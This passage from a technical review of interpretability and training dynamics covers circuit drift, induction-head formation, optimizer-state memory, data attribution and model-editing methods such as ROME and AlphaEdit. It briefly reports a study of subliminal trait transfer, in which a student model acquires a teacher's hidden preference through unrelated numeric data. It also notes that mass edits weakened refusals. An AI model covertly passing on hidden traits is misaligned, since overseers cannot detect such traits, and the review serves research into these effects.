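| POLCA, high-curvature directions | 97% | 36% |

A late breakthrough here is a sharp change in a group's curve after step 1,000, when the overall loss had already levelled off. The choice of directions mattered surprisingly little for finding carries, since random directions reached 90%. Part of the decomposition's advantage over ordinary loss may come from having more chances, because it produces a set of groups for each of up to 50 directions and the table reports the best group. The choice of directions mattered much more for finding late breakthroughs. Kangaslahti and colleagues chose the kind of direction that performed best on this arithmetic task, which probably inflates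 the result somewhat.

They also trained a model with 40 million weights on Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions that lowered the loss overall, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained places where "to" or "from" follows the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, the loss on appositives (phrases that rename the noun before them) tended to fall when the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list, rose, and vice versa. Evidently the two don't improve independently along that direction, since a step that helps one can hurt the other. Grouping by ordinary loss found only a simpler skill, continuing nouns that span several tokens.

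As with Shapley values, the individual credits depend on how one divides the change, even when the total credit doesn't. Anyone who claims that training made two separate changes therefore needs a reason for preferring one set of directions. Kangaslahti and colleagues consider the ideal choice of directions an open question and suggest that non-orthogonal directions might match concepts better.

### The same algorithm in different heads

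Researchers have followed some skills of large language models through training, though no one has worked out a model's full algorithm. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied Pythia models over 300 billion tokens of training. On the task in which John gives Mary a drink, head 6 in layer 4 of the 160-million-weight model became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and stopped being one after about 30 billion. Late in training, another head took over the role of the main successor head, which helps turn "Thursday" into "Friday". Performance on the tasks remained stable.

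To test whether the algorithm had also stayed the same, they worked out how the finished model does the name task. Some heads detect the repeated name, and others use this to steer the "name mover" heads away from it, so that the name movers copy the remaining name. At each checkpoint, they looked for the heads that currently filled these roles and measured how much of the effect at each step passed through them. The share was generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that write the answer. It did not shift dramatically as individual heads took on or lost these roles.

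This is good evidence that the roles persisted, but the part of the computation that those roles don't explain could have changed. The steps came from the finished model, so the method is also better at detecting the final algorithm than at finding a different one. The name task is simple, and Tigges and colleagues warn that harder tasks may allow more varied solutions.

Yao, Boguraev and colleagues followed grammatical agreement in finer detail in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (October 2026). They tested whether models continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" instead of "is", using Pythia-1B and ten training runs of a model with 410 million weights. Pythia-1B got 99% of the sentence pairs right by step 2,000 of 143,000, and 95% at the end. Two heads in layer 15 carried the information about grammatical number early on, but by step 18,000 a head in layer 13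 had become the most important. None of the eleven models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 and at the end.

The neurons that detect a plural subject were much more stable than the heads. At step 18,000, 21 neurons were enough to account for at least half of the effect in two causal tests. All 21 had belonged to the corresponding set at step 8,000, and 18 were still in it at the end. The sets generally shrank during training, though not steadily. Pythia-1B's set had about 42 neurons at step 8,000 and 41 at step 50,000. In two of the smaller models, the number rose sharply just when the training loss spiked.

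Yao and colleagues report that the neurons moved to the new route as the layer-13 head took over. This could reflect a coordinated change in many components or a change in the head alone. If the head learned to read a signal that was already in the residual stream, the neurons before it would appear to switch routes without any change to their own weights. This is plausible given Ji and colleagues' finding that a component's own weights explain only a small part of changes in its sensitivity. One could test it by putting the late version of the head into an early checkpoint and tracing the neurons again.

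Other recent studies also find that the components behind a behaviour can change while the behaviour stays stable. Ji and colleagues saw this in the bracket circuit, and *Representational drift in a code model* (2026) describes a model whose behaviour settles while the neurons that produce it continue to change. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) examined how consistently OLMo-2-1B reuses components across examples of the same task. On its main measure, reuse was 44 to 67% in the first 32 billion tokens of training. Later in the main stage of training, it was 19 to 26% on the name task and at most 7% on a Boolean logic task. A circuit averaged over many examples may therefore describe any single example less well as training continues.

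### The time course of factual recall

In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) followed 160 facts through 40 checkpoints of OLMo-7B. Some of the answers were places, sports or languages, such as the capital of Canada, and others were people's names, such as the director of *The Godfather*. The model reached 80% accuracy on the first group after about 100 billion tokens and on names after about 290 billion. Hakimi and colleagues think names probably took longer because the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places, which makes the right name harder to pick.

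At each checkpoint, the researchers traced which components contributed to each word and sorted them by how widely they contributed. General components were active across whole sentences, while the most specialised helped only with answers about particular facts. The number of active attention heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. General heads stayed general at the next checkpoint 95% of the time, but heads specialised for particular answers kept their role only 48% of the time.

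The overlap in answer-specific heads between the final model and the last checkpoint before it was only 0.2, where 1 would mean identical sets. However, that checkpoint came at 838 billion tokens and the final model was trained on about 2,700 billion, so more than two thirds of training lay between them. The low overlap therefore doesn't show that these heads were still changing rapidly at the end.

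The MLPs looked more stable than the attention heads, but the comparison is uneven. Hakimi and colleagues treated each layer's whole MLP as one component, so they compared 32 MLPs with 1,024 heads. An MLP contains thousands of neurons, so it can remain active on every fact while the neurons responsible for each fact change. They also set a much higher threshold for counting an MLP as active, and they acknowledge that both choices may exaggerate the MLPs' stability. Their tracing method estimates contributions without removing or replacing anything, so it can't show that a newly specialised head was needed for a fact.

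### From timing to cause

Skills and components often appear at about the same time in training. Tigges and colleagues found that name movers emerged after 2 to 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in performance on the name task, and concluded that these heads were responsible. This inference is reasonable because name movers are known to play a part in the task. But other components form in the same period, including induction heads, which continue repeated patterns, so timing alone can't separate their effects.

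Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, experimented on individual checkpoints and found that Pythia models get worse at the name task before they get better. At step 2,000, the model with 160 million weights preferred the right name in only 32% of cases, although its general loss on text was falling. All nine other training runs they examined had the same dip.

The dip occurs because two parts of the model develop at different times. Early on, a group of heads copies the repeated name, which favours the wrong answer. The head that later suppresses this name barely works at step 2,000, when it directs less than 1% of its attention from the end of the sentence to the second mention of the name, compared with 85% at step 3,000. Replacing the copying heads' outputs with averages from sentences without a repeated name shifted the model's preference toward the correct name.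 A measure built only from the finished circuit could easily have missed the copying heads' harmful role.

Dahiya and Blondin also moved the suppressing head's final weights into the early checkpoint. This closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap between the early and final preferences in models with 160 million, 410 million and one billion weights. In a separate test, they replaced the head's output in the final model with an average. Because the head does so little at the early checkpoint, this second test roughly approximates restoring its early weights, and the difference between the two effects gives a rough estimate of how the head's change interacts with the rest of training:

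| Model | Gain from adding the late head to the early model | Loss from removing it from the final model | Estimated interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.60 | 2.66 | 1.06 |
| 410 million | 2.58 | 1.76 | −0.82 |
| 1 billion | 1.53 | 1.59 | 0.06 |

In the largest of the three models, the head contributes about the same amount in both settings, as it would if the update were separable. In the smallest, the head contributes more after the rest of the model has trained further, and in the middle one it contributes less. These estimates use an average output as a stand-in for the head's early weights, which isn't equivalent, so they could change if someone put the early head into the final model.

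These experiments help explain the dip, but not why copying develops first. Dahiya and Blondin suggest that suppression may become useful only once copying has made the repeated name a strong candidate. Alternatively, the training data may teach copying sooner. Both explanations predict the same sequence of checkpoints, so telling them apart would require changing the data or delaying copying during training, then checking whether suppression is delayed as well.

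## Experiments that intervene during training

A researcher who intervenes in training changes one thing and otherwise trains from the same starting weights on the same data. The change must then have caused any systematic difference from the unmodified run. The timing of events in an ordinary run can't establish causation.

Removing a component from a trained network doesn't show whether the network needed to develop it. Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sudden Drops in the Loss* that a behaviour could become vestigial, like the human tailbone, and still be so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it does damage. A network that had never developed the behaviour might have done just as well. Researchers can settle this by changing the training, though they still have to ask what else the intervention changed.

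### A network that learns to look back and copy

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier match for the current token and copies whatever followed it. If a story mentions "Zorvan Pell" and "Zorvan" appears again later, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Pell" next.

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studied how induction heads form in a transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no MLPs. Each input contains two images of characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the images again. If letters stand for the images, an input might be A 0 B 1 A, and the right answer would be 0. Labels are assigned to characters at random in each sequence, so the network can't memorise which label belongs to which character. The main experiments used 50 characters and five labels.

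The solution needs both layers. In layer 1, a previous-token head copies each image into the position of the label that follows it. In layer 2, an induction head at the final image attends to the label position that holds a matching image and copies that label to the output.

At first, the network learned only to divide its probability equally between the two labels in the sequence, which is right half the time. The loss stayed at that level for a while, then fell suddenly, and accuracy reached 99.99%. The network also handled characters it had never seen in training.

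All eight heads in layer 2 came to act at least partly as induction heads. Removing the strongest one left accuracy at about 98%, and so did removing the other seven. Singh and colleagues call the heads additive because the loss falls with each head that they switch back on, but the heads' effects on accuracy aren't additive. Each of the two removals lowers accuracy by about 2 percentage points. Removing all eight heads would lower it by about 50, because the network would have no way to match images and could do little better than guess between the two labels. Most of that drop is an interaction, as with the backup heads in GPT-2 small. The interaction may arise only because accuracy can't rise above 100%, in which case the heads' contributions to the raw scores could still be additive.

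Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one of its eight layer 2 heads at a time. Each head could learn the task alone, but more slowly than the full network did. Head 3 learned fastest alone and was the strongest head in the full network. Head 1 was the second to emerge in the full network but the third slowest to learn alone, so the other heads seem to affect when a head develops.

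### Why three smooth parts can produce a sudden drop

Singh and colleagues explain the sudden drop with a toy model that learns three vectors, a, b and c, whose entries multiply together. With stars for the target values, its loss is

L(a, b, c) = ½ Σ (a*ᵢ b*ⱼ c*ₖ − aᵢ bⱼ cₖ)², summed over all i, j and k

The reason for the drop is easiest to see if each vector is a single number with a target of 1. The loss is then ½(1 − abc)², and gradient descent changes a at the speed

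(1 − abc) × bc

If b and c are both 0.1, a grows at a rate of only 0.01, even though nearly all of the error remains. Each number grows slowly while the other two are small, and once they have grown, all three speed up together.

*Clamping* a part means holding it at a fixed pattern throughout training while the rest learns. In the toy model, this amounts to setting a number to 1 from the start. If the others start at 0.1, the times are as follows, in arbitrary units:

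| Clamped at 1 | Starting speed of a | Time until abc reaches ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| c | 0.1 | 2.3 |
| b and c | 0.9 | 0.6 |

With nothing clamped, the product takes about 8 units of time to reach a tenth of its target and only 2 more to reach nine tenths. On a graph, this looks like a long plateau followed by a sharp rise. With b and c clamped, the remaining error shrinks by the same proportion in every unit of time, which gives an exponential curve with no plateau.

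The plateau comes from a saddle point where all three vectors are zero. The gradient vanishes there, but the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Singh and colleagues prove that a small step of size ε can lower the loss in proportion to ε³. With only two vectors it would be ε², so a third vector makes the plateau harder to leave. The Hessian is also zero there, so a second-order formula would predict no interaction among the three changes, even though the product stays at zero until all three have been made.

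### Clamping the parts of an induction circuit

To look for such parts in the transformer, Singh and colleagues kept only Head 3 in layer 2 and clamped different steps of the computation:

| Clamped from the start | Left to learn | Loss curve |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention of one previous-token head | Everything else | Much the same |
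| Layer 1's attention and copying | Matching and copying in layer 2 | Plateau, then a sharper drop over about 75,000 iterations |
| All steps needed for matching | Copying the label to the output | Smooth exponential |
| Copying the label to the output | Layer 1 and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1 and copying the label | Matching in layer 2 | Closer to exponential |

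They conclude that three parts interact to produce the breakthrough: layer 1 moves each image forward, layer 2 matches images, and layer 2 copies the label. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy.

The evidence is strongest for copying, which the network learned along a smooth curve when it had nothing else left to learn. The curve for matching was only closer to exponential, and none of the clamps left layer 1 as the only part still to be learned. The analogy with the toy model requires layer 1 to learn smoothly, but the experiments don't show that it does.

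The division into parts also helped to explain why using more characters or more labels delayed the breakthrough. With clamps in place, more characters slowed only matching, and more labels slowed only copying. This makes sense because telling 200 characters apart requires more precise matching than telling 50 apart, and more labels give the network more to copy correctly. The result held for most of the five sets of starting weights, although learning with 15 labels was sometimes as fast as with 10.

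Singh and colleagues also took checkpoints from an ordinary run, supplied perfect matching to each and measured the loss. By this measure, copying too appeared suddenly. The measurement was accurate, since in ordinary training copying improves little until matching starts to work. Clamping during training gives a clearer picture than these checkpoints alone, because it shows how copying develops when matching works from the start.

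### Did the parts shape one another?

A clamp supplies a finished part of a network, so it shows how the rest learns once that part is in place. In ordinary training, the parts develop together and may adapt to each other. Singh and colleagues found evidence of such adaptation when they supplied finished weights instead of clamping activity. They froze layer 1 from a trained network and trained a new layer 2 on top. Learning was much faster when layer 1 came from a network with the same starting weights as the new network than when it came from either of two networks with different starting weights.

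The most likely explanation is that training had fitted layer 1 to the layer 2 it started with. Every trained layer 1 worked, but each wrote its results in different directions of the residual stream, and the new layer 2 had to learn to read those directions. The two layers' random starting weights are independent, so a trained layer 1 should match a particular starting layer 2 only if the two had trained together.

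The parts are also less separable than the clamping results suggest. In the full network, five heads in layer 1 don't act as previous-token heads. Removing them while holding layer 2's attention patterns fixed lowered accuracy to 34%, so copying normally relies on layer 1 as well. Forcing every head in layer 1 to attend to the previous token severely slowed learning, perhaps because it stopped some of them from helping with copying.

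A network can learn to work around a clamp. When Singh and colleagues clamped an induction head to attend only to the wrong label, the network still learned smoothly. It copied both labels and then subtracted the wrong one, a method it didn't develop in ordinary training with five labels. A network may therefore learn differently under a clamp than it would without one.

The formation of an induction circuit is a joint revision when measured by loss, because each part does little to lower the loss without the others. But the parts are also separable in that a researcher can supply one while the others learn, and different properties of the data slow different parts. "Separable parts with a joint effect" is therefore a fair description of the functions, but not of the weights, which seem to have adapted to each other. It is still unknown whether the delays add up. One could test this by increasing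 the numbers of characters and labels together and comparing the delay with the sum of the delays from increasing each alone.

### Suppressing and encouraging syntactic attention

Chen and colleagues intervened in the training of BERT-Base, a larger model that learns to fill in blanks in text. Some of its attention heads come to link grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. In ordinary training, this syntactic attention appeared abruptly, and the model's grammar improved soon afterwards.

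To test whether the attention caused the improvement, they added a term to the loss:

L = L_blanks + λ Σ γ(x, y)

Here γ is the largest attention weight between two grammatically related words, x and y. A positive λ penalises syntactic attention and a negative λ rewards it. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps. The language tasks require further training. The grammar test measures how often the model picks the correct sentence from a pair, so guessing scores 50%.

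| Syntactic attention | Loss | Language tasks | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 74% |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 59% | 74% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 69% | 67% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 74% | 75% |

Suppression lowered the grammar score by 7 points and removed the sudden improvement. Chen and colleagues conclude that syntactic attention is necessary for handling complex grammar. But the suppressed model still scored well above chance, and they acknowledge that it eventually learned other ways to represent some of the same abilities. Encouraging syntactic attention had not improved grammar by this stage and made the model worse at other tasks.

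The model also seems to have learned a competing strategy. When Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention, the loss fell sharply at around 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary training. Suppression for the first 3,000 steps slightly improved the final loss, but they chose that duration because it gave the best loss, and the advantage faded with longer training. Much longer suppression prevented the usual surge in syntactic attention even after they lifted the penalty. Lifting it during the early drop in loss produced the worst models, so an intervention's effect can depend heavily on when it ends.

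The penalty may have deprived the model of useful context as well as grammatical structure, because grammatically related words are often close together and informative about each other for other reasons. Penalising attention between grammatically unrelated words at similar distances would help to separate the two effects.

### A cause stored in the optimiser

The causes so far were parts of the network, but training also depends on information that no checkpoint of the weights contains. The common optimiser AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of its recent gradients (the first moment) and one of their squares (the second moment). Suppose two runs have the same weight of 5, but one has a first moment of 1 and the other of 0. If each step keeps 90% of the average and the step size is 0.1, then even with gradients of zero from now on, the first run's weight moves to 4.91 on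 the next step and eventually to 4.1. The second run's weight stays at 5. (AdamW also rescales each step, which this example ignores.)

Qinyang Xu (2026), in *Stored in Optimizer State, Valued by Later Training*, tested whether this memory can carry a behaviour. In subliminal trait transfer, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher's output even though the output doesn't mention it. Xu trained one student on numbers written by a model with a preference for owls, and a matched student on numbers from a neutral model. Xu then stopped both runs, copied the weights, the first moment, the second moment or a combination of these from the owl run into the neutral one, and continued training on data unrelated to owls.

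Transplanting the first moment alone had no immediate effect, because the network's output doesn't depend on it, but it produced growing differences in the weights as training continued. Transplanting the weights and the first moment together reproduced the later effect on behaviour with an error below 1%, while neither alone was enough. This shows that the first moment is a cause of later changes, but not that it interacts with the weights, since their effects could simply add up.

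Later training determined whether the stored difference made the student favour owls more or less. Xu continued the runs along three routes designed to work with, against or across that difference. Over seven repetitions, the average effects on the score for owl-related answers were −0.658, +0.658 and +0.008. The owl data therefore have no fixed effect of their own, and their interaction with the choice between the first two routes is 1.316. On 42 ordinary continuations, the effect was positive in 29 and negative in 13. The signs also vary between runs, so these counts don't show how often ordinary data alone would reverse an effect.

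The credits of individual training steps can also cancel, so a small total effect can be the sum of large opposing ones. In one test on another model, Xu divided the effect among the updates that used the teacher's data, and about 91% of the positive and negative Shapley credits cancelled out.

These experiments used models with at most 1.1 billion weights, and most experiments tracked the models for only 8 or 16 updates after the owl data ended. If each step keeps 90% of the first moment, 43% of a stored gradient remains after 8 steps, but less than 0.01% after 100. The optimiser's memory is therefore most likely to cause wrong attributions soon after a switch in training data, when a change that appears under the new data may be caused by the old data.

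### Removing data and retraining

The most direct way to test whether a training example caused a change is to train again without it. Because this is expensive, researchers often estimate the result with an influence function. For a measure f and a training set of N examples, the estimated effect of removing example a is

(1/N) gᵀ H⁻¹ g_a

where g is the gradient of f, g_a is the gradient of the loss on the example, and H is the Hessian of the training loss. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used this method to find the data behind individual attention heads. They limited the calculation to one head's weights and chose f to measure how well the head did its job.

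They then checked the estimates by retraining four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. During the period when induction heads normally form, they removed or duplicated the examples with the highest estimated influence, up to 10% of the total. Removing these examples delayed the heads' formation and duplicating them sped it up, while doing the same to randomly chosen examples had little effect. Many of the influential examples were highly repetitive, such as XML code, database entries and one text that just repeated "Aczg".

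The heads still eventually reached similar strength in all the runs. They kept developing even when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in the period. Chen, Luo and Pan call the formation of these heads a *collective property* of the training data. The selected examples therefore affected how soon the heads appeared, but no small set of them was necessary.

Removing the examples also weakened in-context learning, the ability to use earlier text to better predict what follows. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as causal evidence that induction heads support the ability, though they acknowledge that other factors could be involved. Repetitive text might also teach a model to use context in ways that don't involve induction heads. Clamping an induction head to its mature pattern while removing the same examples would help to show how much of the decline comes through the heads.

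The influence of training data also depends on when one measures it. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025) found in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* that one example's influence on another can peak or change sign as a model passes from one stage of learning to the next, so an example that helps early in training may do harm later.

### When credit among data sources is interactive

Adding up the influences of single examples assumes that they don't interact. This fails when sources are complementary, so that a skill needs all of them, or redundant, so that any one will do. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, consider questions that require several facts, each available from more than one source. For two facts with two sources each, success is

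v = (z₁ + z₂ − z₁z₂)(z₃ + z₄ − z₃z₄)

where each z is 1 if the source is in the training data and 0 if it isn't. With all four sources, the model succeeds. Removing any one source makes no difference, because a second source still supplies the same fact. Adding any one source to an empty training set makes no difference either, because the other fact is missing. Both tests give every source a credit of zero, although together the sources account for the whole success. The Shapley value gives each a quarter.

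Heidari and colleagues tested this on a task that chains additions together, such as 2 + 4 = 6 followed by 6 + 7 = 13. They divided the training data into 24 groups and trained new models on different combinations of them. They then fitted formulas to the results from 1,024 combinations and used them to predict new results. A formula that only added a credit for each group left 67% of the variation in the new results unexplained, while their best formula with interactions between groups left 7% unexplained.

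They had designed that task to contain strong interactions. When they fine-tuned a language model with seven billion weights on facts about sport and music, the additive formula explained 58% of the variation and a single interactive formula explained 67%. In a news classification task, the two kinds of formula estimated Shapley values almost equally accurately. Interactive credit therefore seems to matter most when a skill combines several facts, or when many sources repeat the same fact.

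Similar examples interact too. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, estimate the interaction between two removals with the cross term described earlier. If s_a and s_b are the shifts in the weights from removing examples a and b, and H_f is the Hessian of the measure f, then

I(a, b) ≈ s_aᵀ H_f s_b

When f is the loss, the interaction is typically positive for similar examples with the same label. Removing both raises the loss more than their separate effects predict, because each can substitute for the other. The interaction is typically negative for similar examples with different labels, which together teach the model the boundary between classes. *ProxySPEX* (2025) found both kinds of interaction among images in a standard dataset.

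Heo and colleagues removed groups of similar examples, retrained models and compared the results with the estimates. Including the interaction improved the rank correlation in all six of their settings, by up to 0.67. Accounting for interactions also helped them choose training data for a language model with eight billion weights. On school mathematics problems, the model scored 19% after training on the examples with the highest individual influence, 47% after training on a random selection, and 53% when the choice took interactions into account. The individually influential examples were probably too alike. But the formula covers only pairs and assumes the shifts in the weights are additive. It would miss three sources that are useful only together, just as a second-order formula misses the interaction at the start of Singh and colleagues' toy model.

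Retraining is also an imperfect standard, because two runs on the same data can differ by chance. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) warns that this noise affects tests that leave out one example at a time. To reduce it, *LoRIF* (2026) compared full and reduced training runs of GPT-2 small that shared the same starting weights and data order. Measuring the effects of 50 examples, with 50 repetitions, took 2,550 runs. Testing every pair of those examples the same way would take 61,250 more.

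## Experiments that edit a fact or a rule

Retraining a network without a source tests where a piece of knowledge came from. In an editing experiment, the researcher instead changes one fact or rule in a trained network and checks which other answers change. The cause of the change is certain, so the difficulty is interpreting how far it spread.

An edit can change the network's other answers for two reasons. The network may derive those answers from the edited item, as when it infers a new nationality from a new birthplace. Or the edit may disturb weights that the network also uses for logically unrelated items. Researchers call both ripple effects. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) sorts them by whether they appear among facts about the same person or thing or among seemingly unrelated facts with similar internal representations. This doesn't separate the two reasons, because changing someone's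 birthplace to France should affect her nationality but not her shoe size, and both are facts about the same person.

### Writing one fact into a layer

The ROME method of Meng and colleagues treats the second weight matrix W of an MLP layer as a memory that maps keys to values. A key k is the pattern of hidden activity that a subject such as "The Space Needle" produces. The value, v = Wk, is what the layer then adds to the residual stream, and it may include the subject's city. If the columns of K are the keys in the memory and the columns of V are their values, then WK should be close to V. An edit Δ has to make one key, k*, return a new value, v*, and otherwise fit the old pairs as well as possible:

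minimise ‖(W + Δ)K − V‖², subject to (W + Δ)k* = v*

If W is already the best fit to the old pairs, the cross terms in the expanded square cancel, and only ‖ΔK‖² remains to be minimised. Write C = KKᵀ, which records how strongly the keys point in each direction, and r = v* − Wk*, the change that the edit has to make to the value. Setting the derivative to zero gives ΔC = λk*ᵀ for some vector λ. Multiplying by C⁻¹ and choosing λ to meet the constraint gives

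Δ = r (C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

This is one column multiplied by one row, so the edit has rank one. It changes the value of any other key k by

Δk = r × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

Another item therefore stays exactly the same only if its key has no overlap with k*, as measured through C⁻¹.

A two-dimensional example shows what overlap does. Each key is two numbers, and each value is a single number, positive for Seattle and negative for Paris. With W = (1, 0.5), the memory assigns three landmarks to Seattle. The edit must change the Space Needle's value from 1 to −1 to move it to Paris.

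| Landmark | Key | Before | Smallest edit | ROME | Edit that protects the market |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space Needle | (1, 0) | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Pike Place Market | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | −0.2 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Gas Works Park | (0, 1) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.09 | 2 |

The smallest edit to the weights, (−2, 0), doesn't take the other keys into account, and it changes Pike Place Market's location to Paris as well. ROME, with C built from the keys for the market and the park, adds (−2, 0.59). This narrowly keeps the market's location as Seattle and slightly changes the park's value. The last edit, (−2, 1.5), is at right angles to the market's key, so it doesn't change the market's value, but it quadruples the park's. With three keys in two dimensions, no edit can change the Space Needle's value without changing at least one of the others. As in the earlier example of two answers stored in the same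 weights, these side effects are spread, not interaction.

In a real model, Meng and colleagues estimated C from Wikipedia text and averaged k* over 50 random openings before the subject's name. They used gradient descent to find a v* that made the new answer likely but barely changed how the model continued phrases like "The Space Needle is a". They then tested 7,500 false facts in GPT-2 XL. After the edit, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of reworded prompts. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was the more probable one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer lowered this figure to 40.4%.

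Some edits also affected text beyond the edited sentence. After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL generated text in which he had invented the first vaccine. But the edits work in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when it is prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark. Meng and colleagues conclude that the two directions of a fact need separate edits, so to that extent they are separable.

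### Protecting what should stay the same

Two later methods extend ROME. MEMIT (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022, *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*) solves the least-squares problem for thousands of new pairs at once and spreads the update over several MLP layers. AlphaEdit (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) projects the update onto the null space of the keys to be preserved, the directions in which an update has no effect on them, as in the last column of the table.

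The proof that AlphaEdit leaves preserved knowledge unchanged covers only the keys that the researchers chose to preserve, usually those of 100,000 facts sampled from Wikipedia. It also requires directions in which these keys have no component. Real keys have few such directions, so Fang and colleagues included any direction whose eigenvalue was below 0.01. After 2,000 edits to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights, the new answer had the higher probability in 98.9% of cases with AlphaEdit, compared with 65.7% with MEMIT. Accuracy on similar subjects still fell from 89.5% to 67.9% with AlphaEdit.

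Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, obtained nearly the same figures. The method remained effective up to 3,000 edits, the most that Fang and colleagues had tried, and deteriorated after about 5,000. Its advantage varied across newer model families, and large numbers of edits also weakened the models' refusals of unsafe requests.

The choice of protected keys can greatly affect how much editing damages a model's other abilities. Kwon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Moir*, made 20,000 AlphaEdit edits to Qwen3-8B. The edited model solved 10.9% of a set of school mathematics problems when the keys came from Wikipedia, and 79.9% when they came from text that the model had generated itself, starting from a single random token. Most of the damage with Wikipedia keys was therefore avoidable and came from the editing method. The Wikipedia result alone could have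 been mistaken for evidence that facts and arithmetic are so entangled that they have to change together.

### How far an edit ought to spread

Protecting a key makes sense only if its value should stay the same. If the United States changes its president, the first lady normally changes too, but the capital and the currency don't, as *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) points out. RippleEdits, a widely used benchmark, tests both the facts that should change after an edit and those that shouldn't. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) illustrates the benchmark with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling. The model should then change its answers about the profession of Prince's sibling and about the sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince, but not its answer about Prince's mother.

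Scores on such tests are hard to compare, because RippleEdits checks consequences only for edits that succeeded. Park and Jo added a correction to their editing method that made many more edits succeed, including harder ones, and the score for logical consequences appeared to fall. The score did not fall on the few edits that succeeded both with and without the correction. A method that makes more edits succeed can therefore look worse at spreading changes, because its score includes harder edits.

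Prince's family is an easy case. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, argue that for many edits nobody knows what should follow. If a model learns that Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau are compatriots, it isn't clear whether it should make both of them American, both Canadian, or something else. The philosopher David Lewis's proposal, to choose the possible world most similar to the actual one, doesn't settle this, because it isn't clear which world that is. More drastic edits are harder still. If the moon were made of cheese, the Apollo astronauts might have brought back cheese and reported it as rock, or they might not have. An edit like this would be a demanding test of an editing method, but nobody can say which answers would be correct. The cube law of gravity raises the same difficulty, since it leaves open whether the Earth's year changes.

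The conclusions a person should draw from new information also depend on what they already believe. Finding that an unseen object is a green apple is slight evidence that all ravens are black, because the object could have been a white raven. If the apple was the last unseen object in the world, and every raven seen before it was black, then all ravens are black. Two rational people with different beliefs about how much remains unseen will therefore draw different conclusions from the same apple. Judging whether an edited model revised its beliefs sensibly requires knowing its other beliefs, and Hase and colleagues knew of no editing study that had checked them.

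They also question whether language models have beliefs to revise. A model trained on text by millions of authors may simulate many points of view, so an edit might change only one simulated author's opinion. Or a model may be more like a database, whose maintainers are responsible for keeping it consistent. Training to predict the next token on a fixed body of text never required a model to revise anything, so a few more steps of the same training may not trigger a revision process.

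These objections make it hard to say that an edit *failed* to spread. Researchers can still measure how far it spread, which is what matters for deciding whether two updates are separable.

### A Bayesian standard

To get an answer key, Hase and colleagues built an artificial world with known rules. They generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and made some properties depend on others. A person's occupation, for example, depended on where the person had studied. They trained a small transformer with 83 million weights on these sentences and fitted a Bayesian model to the same data. The Bayesian model predicts an occupation by averaging over the possible schools:

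p(occupation | person) = Σ p(occupation | school) × p(school | person)

Suppose 80% of one school's graduates are architects, compared with 10% of another's. If the model assigns a 90% probability to someone having attended the first school and 10% to the second, the probability that this person is an architect is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73. If an edit changes the school probabilities to 5% and 95%, the probability that the person is an architect should fall to 0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.135.

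Hase and colleagues then edited the transformer with rank-one fine-tuning of its MLP matrices. The table shows how often the transformer's answers matched the Bayesian model's after edits that should have changed the answer to a dependent question.

| Question | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Edited fact | 90% | 100% |
| Dependent fact about the same subject | 97% | 1% |
| Same property of another subject | 91% | 90% |
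| Dependent property of another subject | 98% | 98% |

A network that kept its old answer to the dependent question would score zero, so the edits had almost none of the effect they should have had on dependent answers. They changed the requested fact and left other subjects alone. By this measure, the change to the fact was separable from its consequences.

The Bayesian standard is open to question because, in its published form, it predicts a person's occupation only from their school, without using the sentences that state the occupation directly. This suits the artificial world, where the occupation in each such sentence is a fresh draw from those typical of the school. In the real world, however, someone who had often read that a woman was a film producer would be right to keep believing it after learning that she had attended a different school. Hase and colleagues acknowledge that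 many Bayesian models are possible.

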